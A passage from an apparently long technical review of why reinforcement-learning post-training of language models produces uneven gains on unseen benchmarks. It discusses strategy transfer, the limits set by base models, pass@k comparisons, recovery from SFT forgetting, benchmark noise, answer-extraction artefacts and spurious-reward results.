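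A weak base model can't fully explain the failure, because the same model had learned derivation and used it successfully on functions it had never seen. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model on this task, reached only 27.1% even on the familiar type of puzzle after the same kind of training. The stronger model also wasn't reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The checker runs the function on every submitted string, counts only distinct correct answers and lowers the score for surplus ones. The model earned its reward during training by solving the puzzles, mostly with the better method, but often failed to use that method when the puzzles changed.

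Pang and Wang repaired much of this by adding an equal number of puzzles with exactly one correct answer. These puzzles are less like the test, which asks for several answers, and they aren't consistently harder, but they rarely reward guessing. For example, if a function writes the difference between two digits twice, 16 of the 100 possible two-digit inputs produce 22, so a guess succeeds about one time in six. With a one-answer function, a guess succeeds one time in a hundred, and the gap widens with each extra digit. So when GRPO compares a group of answers to a one-answer puzzle, the correct ones are much more likely to have used derivation, and the update strengthens it.

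On the puzzles with changed lengths, the mixed training raised derivation to 92% and accuracy to 25%. Across three runs with different seeds and samples of training data, accuracy averaged 21.7% with the mixed training and 5.3% without it. Adding more functions with several answers, so that both models saw the same variety, didn't help. Two other changes that made guessing less effective, a minimum answer length and extra constraints on the digits, also increased derivation.

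This is the best causal evidence for the view, since changing the training tasks changed the strategy and then the score. But the choice of strategy probably accounts for less than half of the improvement. Suppose the original model's 6% accuracy came entirely from answers that used derivation. Raising the share of such answers from 48% to 92%, with no change in how well derivation worked, would lift accuracy to about 11.5%. Accuracy actually rose to 25%, so the mixed model also carried out its derivations much more successfully. Part of this difference may come from how answers were labeled, because Pang and Wang count everything except pure guessing as derivation, and some derivations are better than others.

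Other results also show that a good strategy isn't enough. One-answer puzzles give no practice in finding several answers. When they made up three quarters of the training, the model used derivation even more often than with an equal mix, but was less accurate. In a sample of answers, errors in carrying out the method rose from 24.2% to 32.8%.

Pang and Wang also looked for the strategy in the models' internal activations. Before the model trained only on many-answer puzzles had written any reasoning, a simple classifier could predict an answer's strategy better than chance. For the mixed model, the prediction became reliable only after the model had written out its analysis of the function. The first model seems to have started with a default strategy, which is close to what the two-stage theory assumes, while the mixed model chose one after working out what the puzzle required.

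It is unclear how much of this applies beyond the puzzles. On six maths benchmarks, the base model averaged 35.1%, the original trained model 35.9% and the mixed model 39.8%. Such a gain from training on digit strings would be striking, but the biggest differences come from tests with only 30 or 40 problems. For example, on AIME 2025 the mixed model solved three problems and the original trained model solved none. The main results also come from only one base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Pang and Wang chose because the puzzles were neither too easy nor too hard for it.

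### Five kinds of reasoning

Most benchmarks mix several kinds of reasoning, so a total score can stay flat while its parts move in different directions. Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, built a test that separates five of them:

- calculation, such as finding a prime factor
- enumeration, or listing every case that meets a condition
- simulation, or following a process step by step
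- fact retrieval, such as recalling the right theorem
- diagnosis, or finding the error in a flawed solution

The test covers these in maths, science, coding and tasks that need little reasoning, with 50 to 200 questions for each combination. Enumeration in this test is a skill that some problems require, unlike the brute-force guessing in Pang and Wang's puzzles.

Bai and colleagues used the 14-billion-parameter models that Huan and colleagues had trained on maths, and repeated the training on smaller models. The five scores were fairly balanced after RL, in physics as well as maths, but uneven after SFT. In the 4-billion-parameter SFT model, the score for diagnosis in maths rose to about three times the baseline, while the scores for enumeration and simulation fell below it. Neither method transferred much from maths to tasks that need little reasoning, though the RL model's scores stayed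 more even.

They also tracked a 1.7-billion-parameter model during RL. All five skills improved quickly at first and then levelled off, but by different amounts. In maths, simulation was strongest throughout, and enumeration and fact retrieval gained little. In physics, calculation led and fact retrieval kept improving. Scores on two benchmarks that need different mixtures of these skills would therefore follow different curves in the same run, even if every skill improved steadily.

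This helps to explain uneven gains but not losses, since no skill declined in that run. Questions that can only be solved by simulation also test whether a model can simulate, while the two-stage theory concerns whether it uses simulation when other methods are available. A model could have a balanced profile on this test and still use a poor strategy on an open problem, as Pang and Wang's did. The judgement of balance rests largely on the shapes of radar charts, which show a broad contrast between RL and SFT more clearly than small changes.

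### Measuring overlap before training

Researchers can use this view to predict gains only if they can measure how much the strategies for two tasks overlap without first seeing how the scores change. A task's subject is a poor substitute for that measure. In Pang and Wang's experiment, puzzles that looked less like the test prepared the model for it better. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports a similar result on a larger scale. RL on chat prompts, scored by a trained reward model, improved maths and coding nearly as much as RLVR on maths problems did. Supporters of the strategy view can reply that chat prompts must call on the same strategies, but without an independent measure of overlap, they could explain any result this way.

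Wang, Salekin and colleagues (2026), in *RISED*, come closest to such a measure for RL. They trained a model on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and tested it every 25 steps on three other environments, which involve databases, household objects and apps. A language model tagged each attempt with behaviours from a list of 82, such as revising a plan after a failure or repeating an action that had failed. Wang and colleagues then measured how similar each environment's mix of behaviours was to WebShop's. This similarity had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the gains on the other three environments. The correlation was only 0.18 when they instead compared gradients, the directions in which each task would push the model's weights.

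The result supports the idea that shared behaviour matters, but it rests on three environments measured repeatedly, so it could mostly reflect fixed differences between them. When Wang and colleagues counted only desirable behaviours, the correlation was −0.52, so environments that shared more of these behaviours with WebShop improved less, which is awkward for a simple version of the view. Perhaps the model was already doing well in those environments and had less to gain. They also took the behaviour profiles from the same checkpoints as the scores, so the measure describes transfer as it happens and doesn't forecast it.

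*The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the same limitation, because its comparison requires training on every task first. The researchers trained a separate robot-control model on each of ten tasks and compared the changes in the weights. Tasks that produced similar changes also tended to benefit from the same training, with correlations that averaged 0.50 and ranged from 0.22 to 0.79.

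For SFT, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, forecast before training how a model's accuracy will change in different subjects. They use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations down into features that each tend to stand for one concept. They put worked solutions from the training set into the prompt and record which features change most. In one test, 57 of the top 100 matched the features that SFT later changed. They then measure how strongly worked examples from another subject affect those same features. The resulting score had a correlation above 0.7 with the changes in accuracy across the subjects of MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

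The method needs the training answers in advance, but in RL the model writes them during training. Zhang and colleagues describe their extension to RL as an initial step. Like c, their score measures how strongly training affects a subject, not which methods work there.

So for RL, researchers mostly infer overlap afterwards. As a compromise, they could use the transfer equation to estimate c early in a run and predict the rest. In the example above, suppose that by an early checkpoint A's share has risen from 0.40 to 0.60 on the training questions and from 0.30 to 0.39 on the new task. The odds of A against B have grown by a factor of 2.25 in training and 1.5 on the new task. Since 1.5 is the square root of 2.25, c is 0.5, and A's share on the new task should reach 0.61 when its share in training reaches 0.9. If it didn't, the assumption of fixed features would be wrong. To predict the score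 as well, researchers would need to know how often each strategy succeeds on the new task, which they could estimate from the base model's answers.

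## The view that the base model decides which gains appear

In the transfer equation, RL multiplies a strategy's old probability, so a strategy that the base model never uses stays unused. Another view builds on this and holds that RL mostly makes the model more likely to do what it already could, so the base model largely determines which unseen benchmarks will improve. On this view, gains look irregular because pre-training covered some kinds of problems well and others barely, and outsiders rarely know which.

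The way RL works lends this view some support, because the algorithm can reward only answers that the model gives. Suppose the model samples a group of eight answers per problem. It learns nothing from a group with no correct answer. If it solves a problem 3.5% of the time, about one group in four contains at least one correct answer. At 0.5%, about one group in 25 does, and at one in a million, about one in 125,000.

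Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* by training four Qwen models to produce a line from a film. The reward was sparse, given only when an answer contained the exact line.

| Model | Produced the line before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
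| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

They then used SFT to raise the starting rates to between 8% and 43%, and RL took all four models above 92%. When they instead trained the line out of the models, RL never brought it back. The reward was the same throughout, so the starting rate must explain the difference.

### More reliable on fewer problems

The best-known evidence for this view comes from realistic tasks. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their RL-trained versions in maths, coding and visual reasoning, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RL models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a maths test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its RL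 version.

They also followed one run over time. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of competition problems, and tested it on 821 others from the same collection. MATH500 served as the out-of-distribution test, though it is also a maths test.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
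| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The timing on MATH500 fits the view well. In the first 150 steps, the model made 95% of its pass@1 gain on MATH500 but only half of its gain on the training problems. The base model could already solve 96% of MATH500 within 256 attempts, so RL only had to make existing solutions more reliable. The evidence for narrowing is weaker on MATH500 than on Omni-MATH. Pass@256 on MATH500 rose at first, then fell to only four problems below its starting point, compared with a loss of about 43 problems on Omni-MATH.

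Individual problems show the same pattern. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 at least once, and its RL version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of coding problems, the base model solved 23 and the RL model solved 20, including one that the base model had not solved.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's results. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing at random 1,024 times per problem would get 64% of the problems right at least once. Yue and colleagues therefore removed 12 problems that seemed guessable and read the reasoning behind the rarest successes on the other 18. The base model solved seven of the 18 only rarely, and at least five of those had a sound solution. The RL model solved six only rarely, and four of those had a sound solution. The curves also crossed in coding, where a wrong program rarely passes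 every test. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the crossing.

Their broader claim, that every line of reasoning the RL model uses was already present in the base model, is less secure. It rests partly on a check of two problems, in which the base model gave high probability to the RL model's answers. They also found that training on a stronger model's reasoning can widen what a model can do. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on written reasoning from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base at every number of attempts.

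### What the two sides measured

The main reply came from Liu and colleagues (2025), whose ProRL study used prolonged RL and reported gains beyond the base model. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, point out that the two groups looked at different tasks. Yue and colleagues used standard maths and coding tests, which pre-training covers heavily, while ProRL succeeded on synthetic reasoning tasks where base models do poorly. After RL, a test can reveal few new abilities if the base model could already solve nearly all of its problems within 256 attempts, and few lost abilities if the base model could solve almost none of them.

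Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern within one study. The large increases in pass@1024, such as the one on BoxNet, generally came where the base model rarely succeeded. In one case, Gemma's pass@1024 rose while its pass@1 fell.

The training before RL also matters. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL directly to checkpoints saved during pre-training, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. When SFT came first, RL tended to sharpen existing behaviour instead, according to Qu's summary in *Primitives and Paths* (2026). Checkpoints with higher pass@k before RL generally had higher pass@k afterwards, so the base model's results predicted the outcome but did not cap it. On six benchmarks outside maths, RL left scores essentially unchanged.

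Qu describes experiments in which researchers controlled the mixture of pre-training data and then applied several RL algorithms. At every model size, RL concentrated the answers on patterns that the models had learned in pre-training. Which pattern became dominant depended on model size, even when the pre-training data were the same, so results from small models may not apply to much larger ones.

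### Recovering what earlier training lost

If SFT comes before RL, a gain from RL may only restore an ability that SFT damaged. This matters for Chu and colleagues' card game, where RL started from a checkpoint already trained with some SFT. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, repeated the experiment and tested many checkpoints during training. They trained Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen-2.5-7B with the original values for the face cards, then tested them with the new values.

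Llama had learned the answer format by checkpoint 50, when it solved 12.4% of the puzzles with new values. Its score peaked at 17.5% at checkpoint 140 and had fallen to 9.0% by checkpoint 1,100. Over the same period its loss, the prediction error that SFT minimises, kept falling and its accuracy under the original rules kept rising, so neither measure showed the decline. RL from checkpoint 1,100 brought the score on new values back to 15.4%, recovering three quarters of the loss in score. For Qwen, an earlier version of the work by Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, reports a peak of 19.7%, a fall to 17.1% and a recovery to 19.7%.

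These percentages are all consistent with a test of 234 puzzles. Llama went from 41 correct to 21 and then up to 36, while Qwen went from 46 to 40 and back to 46. On a test of this size, the standard error of a score near 17% is about 2.5 points, so Qwen's dip could be chance, but Llama's is much less likely to be.

RL raised Llama's score only when it started from checkpoints between about 420 and 1,200. Jin and colleagues also ran RL from 16 checkpoints of Qwen, seven of which appear here.

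| SFT checkpoint | Original rules, before RL | New values, before RL | New values, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.09% | 19.67% | 16.67% |
| 300 | 32.05% | 17.52% | 13.25% |
| 500 | 32.05% | 15.38% | 18.38% |
| 800 | 46.58% | 14.10% | 19.67% |
| 1,100 | 57.26% | 13.68% | 16.24% |
| 1,300 | 60.70% | 17.95% | 8.55% |
| 1,600 | 67.52% | 12.82% | 9.83% |

In the full set, RL raised the score of every checkpoint between 400 and 1,100 and lowered that of all the others. The best score after RL, 19.67%, only matched what SFT alone had reached at checkpoint 100.

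Jin and colleagues propose that RL needs a balanced mix of right and wrong answers, with the model solving roughly 40% to 80% of the training puzzles. This can't fully explain the Qwen results. Checkpoints 300 and 500 had the same accuracy under the original rules, yet RL hurt one and helped the other. At checkpoint 1,300 the accuracy was 61%, well inside the range, and RL halved the score on new values. They also suggest that too much SFT makes a model's answers so uniform that RL has little to explore, which would fit the late checkpoints better.

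RL can restore performance lost in SFT because many hands of cards have several correct formulas, and the checker used in RL accepts them all, while SFT penalises every formula except the one in the training data. Jin and colleagues also split each weight matrix into directions (singular vectors) and their strengths (singular values). Training barely changed the strengths, and putting the old ones back made almost no difference to the scores. Putting the old directions back changed the scores much more. They take this as a sign that training reorients what the model has, though they don't offer it as a complete causal account.

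They conclude that RL restores out-of-distribution ability and rarely exceeds the earlier peak. The comparison is somewhat biased against RL, because the earlier peak is the best of many noisy scores. The conclusion also fits their average score on public benchmarks better than it fits the individual scores. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B with SFT on reasoning examples and then with RL on maths. Its average on six benchmarks outside maths fell from 55.3% to 51.1% after SFT and rose to 54.6% after RL. But on two broad knowledge tests, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, RL took the model more than four points above its original score, while on IFEval it recovered almost none of a nine-point loss.

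Skipping SFT didn't avoid the problem. After 400 steps of RL directly on the same Qwen model, its score fell from 74.5% to 6.5% on a safety test and from 33.9% to 15.2% on GPQA. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The model had probably stopped answering in a usable form, which doesn't mean it had lost the knowledge.

### How much pre-training is enough

Outsiders don't know exactly what data most models were pre-trained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue avoided this problem by pre-training their own models on 10 billion tokens of synthetic arithmetic word problems. These models have 100 million parameters, far fewer than the others discussed here. The researchers control a problem's difficulty through the number of arithmetic operations it needs, and its context through the story, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They count an answer as correct only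 if every step is also right, which rules out lucky guesses.

Zhang and colleagues pre-trained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations. This base model sometimes solved problems with 11 to 14 operations within 128 attempts, but almost never solved those with 15 to 20. They then ran RL on problems from one of four difficulty ranges. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as in Yue and colleagues' results. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on both harder groups, by up to 42 points, even though neither pre-training nor RL had included problems with 15 to 20 operations.

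They call the middle range, where problems are difficult for the model but not out of reach, its "edge of competence." Easier problems leave the model little to learn, and it almost never earns a reward on much harder ones. They advise choosing RL problems that the model usually fails but solves at least once in many attempts, and repeating the selection as the model improves.

Another experiment varied the context of the problems. Pre-training included problems of every difficulty in context A, but only the simplest ones, with two operations, in context B. The share of context B varied between models. All the models received the same RL data, with half the problems in each context, at every difficulty from 2 to 20 operations.

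When simple problems in context B made up none or only 0.1% of the pre-training data, a large amount of RL failed to teach the models to solve problems in that context. When these simple problems made up 1%, the models learned to solve even the problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points.

Half of the RL problems were in context B, so this result doesn't show transfer to a context missing from RL. "Unseen" here refers to pre-training only. The result does suggest that a benchmark score can stay flat even when the RL data contain very similar problems, if pre-training never prepared the model for them. The 1% threshold comes from experiments with tiny models and two story templates, and may be quite different for a large model trained on web pages.

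Developers can also fill such gaps with mid-training, a stage between pre-training and RL in which the model continues to predict text, but from a narrower set of data. Zhang and colleagues compared RL alone with mid-training followed by RL, using the same total compute. The combination did 10.8% better on the hardest problems.

### Denser rewards and deeper programs

If the obstacle is that correct answers are too rare to earn a reward, rewarding partial progress might overcome it. Clay and colleagues tried this on an AIME 2025 problem that asks how many pairs of whole numbers satisfy an equation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved it in 3.9% of attempts. RL with a reward only for the correct answer raised this to 10.2%. They then used a dense reward, in which a language model gave credit for each of five steps towards the solution, and the success rate rose to 92.2%. On the film quotation, a reward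 for getting closer to the exact words raised Qwen3-1.7B's success rate from about 0.5% to nearly 50%.

Clay and colleagues present these results as a challenge to the claim that RL can't take a model beyond its base. The results do show that the reward matters as well as the starting success rate. But a model that solves a problem 3.9% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, so by Yue and colleagues' measure the model already had this ability. When SFT had first suppressed the correct answer to 0%, the model never reached it, even with the dense reward, though it did learn some of the intermediate steps. The experiment also gives no evidence about unseen tasks, because the model trained on the same problem it was tested on, with a reward built around that problem's solution.

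*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) reports a harder test of whether RL can teach new combinations of known skills. Qwen3-8B is given three pairs of coloured grids and must write the program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. It builds programs from 119 basic operations, and a program's depth is the number of operations applied one after another. Before fine-tuning, the model could not do the task at all.

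After SFT on single operations only, the model solved none of 500 depth-2 tasks in 512 attempts each. Four versions of RL left its pass@64 at 1% or less, although the RL data included tasks at every depth from 1 to 5. Ma and Anand then added 100 depth-2 examples to the SFT data, which raised pass@64 on depth-2 tasks to 20.4% in the model they used for RL. RL added 2.1 points, but the gain was no longer detectable at 512 attempts. A model trained on 250 such examples started at 35.2%, and RL produced no detectable gain. None of the SFT models they tested improved detectably at depth 3 or 4.

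Partial credit produced no detectable gain at depth 2 or 3 in either of two runs, one rewarding correct parts of a program and the other rewarding each grid the program got right. So Clay and colleagues' success with dense rewards doesn't extend to every task, perhaps because a partly correct grid gives little information about which operation is missing.

The quality of the SFT examples mattered much more. Some depth-2 programs have a one-step equivalent. For example, flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees. With 100 depth-2 examples per model, SFT on programs with no one-step equivalent gave an average pass@64 of 18.3% when the grids shown also ruled out one-step solutions. The average fell to 6.9% when the grids for these programs were chosen less carefully, and it was below 1% when the programs had one-step equivalents.

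These results conflict with work by Yuan and colleagues (2025), who taught a model two functions separately and found that RL could then teach it to apply one after the other. A likely reason is that their model was told which functions to combine, while Ma and Anand's had to find the right one among more than 14,000 ordered pairs of operations. Ma and Anand's model also wrote programs without reasoning first, but the results were similar when they started from SFT examples that included reasoning.

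### Telling "made likelier" from "newly learned"

The claim that RL only makes existing answers more likely can't be wrong if taken literally. A language model gives every possible string of tokens some probability, however small, so any answer it learns was already possible. Qu proposes the more useful question of whether the base model produces correct solutions often enough for RL to find them with the number of samples it will use.

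A model may still be able to solve a problem even if none of its sampled solutions is correct. If it fails 64 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 4.6% (at 95% confidence), and even after 1,024 failures it could be 0.3%. Qu's own experiment shows that RL may need very few early successes. Three models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters learned two operations on strings of digits almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 problems that combined the operations, with 64 attempts at each. RL then left both Qwen models at zero but raised Gemma-3-1B's pass@1 to 48% on average. According to the logs, Gemma had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once before RL, or about one success in 20,000 attempts.

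Gemma's result can reasonably be called either amplification or new learning, because RL made a behaviour thousands of times more common and turned a useless ability into a useful one. How much more common the behaviour became is more informative than the label. To measure this, researchers would have to sample the base model on both the training and test problems, with a budget close to that of the RL run. They would also need problems whose answers are hard to guess, or a way to check the reasoning steps.

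Qu also suggests measuring the component skills separately, to determine whether a model needs help combining skills it already has or needs other training first to supply a missing one. One test is to give the model the first few steps of a correct solution. If its success rate jumps, it can carry out the later steps but has trouble reaching them. Measuring component skills is less well established than the first measurement. In one of Qu's tests, models that scored about zero on an operation alone still learned to use it in combinations, and Qu accepts that component scores have not yet been shown to improve predictions.

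The base model can make some gains on unseen benchmarks very hard to reach, but the RL data help determine which of the others appear. If the base model alone determined this, two RL runs from the same base model should widen or narrow what it can solve on the same benchmarks, whatever they train on. Cheng and colleagues found otherwise when they trained one copy of Qwen on maths and another on maths and code. Pass@1024 on the coding benchmark CodeContests rose for one copy and fell for the other. Pang and Wang also got very different scores on strings of a new length by changing only the training puzzles.

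## The view that much of the irregularity is measurement error

Sceptics think many changes in benchmark scores may not reflect changes in what the model can do, although the explanations so far assume they do. Some popular tests have only 30 or 40 questions, researchers often sample few answers and train each model only once, and the pre-training data may have contained the test questions. Under these conditions, scores can jump or move in opposite directions with no change in ability.

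### Chance on a 30-question test

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly on a 30-question test such as AIME. If it answers each question once, the standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or 9.1 percentage points. About one time in three, the score will be more than 9 points away from the true 50%. If it answers each question 32 times, there are 960 answers, and the standard error falls to √(0.25 / 960), or 1.6 points.

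The difference between two checkpoints' scores contains the errors of both, so its standard error is √2 times that of a single score: 12.9 points with one attempt per question and 2.3 points with 32. A curve with many checkpoints looks even rougher. If a model didn't change at all over ten checkpoints, its highest and lowest scores would still differ by about 28 points on average with one attempt per question, and by about 5 points with 32. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about RL on small budgets, mentions a ranking based on 36 samples that changed when the evaluation grew to 500 samples.

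These figures cover only the random error from sampling answers. The choice of questions and the training seed add error that more attempts don't reduce.

| Source of error | Do more attempts per question reduce it? | What else reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling of answers | Yes | More questions |
| Choice of questions | No | More questions |
| Training seed | No | More training runs |

Suppose a model solves half the problems in a large pool 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A random test of 30 problems might include 18 of the easier ones. Choosing the problems at random gives the test score a standard error of 7.3 points as an estimate of the model's score on the whole pool, however many attempts it gets at each problem. Most of this error cancels when two checkpoints are compared on the same test, because both get the same mix of easier and harder problems. Part of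 it remains if training helps with some problems more than others, so a model can really improve on those 30 problems without improving on another 30.

The training seed matters when the claim is about a training recipe, because the same recipe run with a different data order could produce a better or worse checkpoint. Thousands of attempts by one checkpoint measure its performance precisely, but not this variation between runs.

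### Which published gains survived

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured these effects by running nine open models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each on maths tests, changing only the seed for sampling answers. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The 15-point figure is probably a range of scores rather than a standard deviation, because independent answers to 30 questions can't produce a standard deviation much above 9.1 points.

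Other settings also affected scores. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, moved scores by up to 15 points. Running one model on a different computer cluster changed its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points, and switching the evaluation software lowered another model's score from 22.2% to 17.7%. Comparing a base model's score from one paper with an RL model's score from another can therefore show a gain that doesn't exist.

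They then retested published models under the same conditions, with ten runs on each AIME test and three on MATH500. The table shows some RL models scoring lower than the models they started from, and it gives standard deviations across runs.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (start) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
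| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (start) | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 8.7 ± 3.9 | 64.3 ± 0.5 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 8.8 ± 2.5 | 79.4 ± 0.3 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues did not find the gains of 10 to 15% that the developers of the Open-RS models had reported on several tests. Among the models trained from R1-Distill, they found robust gains only for DeepScaleR. RL worked better on Qwen models without earlier instruction tuning, with clear gains on MATH500 and two other tests. Some of these Qwen models also improved on AIME 2024 but hardly at all on AIME 2025, and Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting. Overfitting isn't the only possible reason, because AIME 2025 was harder for these models from the start.

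The verdict is a little too harsh on some models, because one of their charts compares averages over ten runs with the spread of single runs. An average of ten runs has a standard error about three times smaller than that spread. FastCuRL's gain of 4.7 points on AIME 2025 is 2.3 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be only luck in sampling answers. The retests also cover only one published checkpoint per recipe, so they don't measure variation between training seeds.

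### Repeating the training run

Several teams have since repeated whole RL runs. Scores averaged over many questions usually differ by about a point between runs. In *MLToolBench* (2026), three runs of a 35-billion-parameter model on machine-learning tasks scored 44%, 42% and 43% on out-of-distribution tasks, a standard deviation of 1.0 point, the same as on in-distribution tasks. *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026) reports two runs for each of three methods on a model that handles images and text. Average out-of-distribution scores stayed within 0.2 points of their mean, while scores on a single in-distribution geometry test varied by up to 0.8. Larger models may vary less between runs. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which covers RL on coding problems, the standard deviation was at most 0.5 points for 32-billion-parameter models and 0.7 to 1.0 for 7-billion-parameter ones.

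Scores on individual benchmarks can vary more between runs than pooled scores do. *PRIOR* (2026) gives results for three RL runs of a 7-billion-parameter model on five visual benchmarks. For one of its two starting points, the standard deviation ranged from 0.8 to 3.4 points on single benchmarks but was 1.1 when all the questions were pooled. *SD-Search* (2026), which reports five runs of a 3-billion-parameter model, also warns against drawing conclusions from single small tests. Even a long test doesn't remove this error. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the seed of a fine-tuning run moved scores on a 1,000-question test about twice as much as the choice of questions would.

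These estimates are rough. If three runs have a standard deviation of 1.0 point, the true standard deviation could be between 0.5 and 6.3 points (at 95% confidence). If it were 5 points, a team would need 16 runs of each of two recipes to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between them, 44 of each for a 3-point difference, and nearly 100 of each for a 2-point difference. Vinitsky (2026) notes in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms* that even 50 seeds can be too few in RL research generally.

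### Answers that the scoring program misses

Scores also depend on the program that extracts the final answer from the model's text. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) tested released base models and their RL versions on up to 500 questions from each of several benchmarks, including three multiple-choice tests outside maths. Lyu scored the same outputs twice, first with answer extractors from public code and then with one that accepts an answer either in plain text or in a LaTeX box, the format common in maths training.

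For four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, the average gain on the three tests was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with Lyu's, so 82% of the apparent gain came from the format of the answers. The base models often wrote something like "The correct answer is B", while the RL models more often put the B in a box, which most of the public extractors checked first. When language models read a sample of the responses, the estimated share was 77%. For one pair on one test, the same outputs produced a gain of 30.6 points with two public extractors, a gain of 1.0 with a third and a loss of 1.8 with a fourth.

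Lyu chose which extractors to use on these tests, so the 82% isn't a correction to published results. The figure may not apply to larger models either. For a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with another recipe, only about 2% of the gain came from format.

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) separates format learning from transfer in another way. Its base model, Qwen3-4B, scored only 13% on MATH-500, largely because it didn't follow the answer template. On GSM8K, where the base model already used the right format, RL still raised the score from 83% to 88%. The GSM8K gain is better evidence of transfer than the larger gain on MATH-500.

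### Gains from random rewards

A score can also rise for reasons unrelated to what the reward was meant to train. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems with GRPO but replaced the usual reward. In one run, a coin toss decided whether each answer earned a 1 or a 0, and in another, only answers that matched a wrong label earned a 1.

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
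|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Agreement with the base model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |
| Coin toss | 21.4 |

Sampling error can't explain these gains, because the standard error of a difference on 500 questions is at most 3.2 points. The same spurious rewards had little effect on Llama and OLMo 2 models or made them worse. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, rewards not based on correct answers changed Qwen's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

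Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to a habit the model learned in pre-training. Before RL, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, though it couldn't run the code. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, and the others about a third of the time. After training with random rewards, 95.6% of answers contained code. Making the model start its answer with a sentence about using Python raised its score by 15 points without any training, but the same sentence lowered the scores of Llama models.

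It is less clear how random rewards could strengthen a habit, since a good answer is as likely to get a negative advantage as a positive one. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO's clipping. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 85% can rise without reaching the upper limit, because 1.2 × 85% is more than 100%, but clipping stops downward pressure at 68%. Random rewards therefore tend to make likely tokens more likely. Without clipping, runs with different seeds improved or got worse by chance. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* keeps this explanation.

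Others suspect contamination, meaning that the model saw the test questions in pre-training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in RLVR rewards, cites evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), which replicated the contrast between Qwen and Llama, adds that a mismatch in the prompt format probably made Qwen's starting score too low.

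*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both explanations. It reports gains on training data that its researchers believe is uncontaminated, and attributes them to the model's strength. A stronger model writes fewer wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes.

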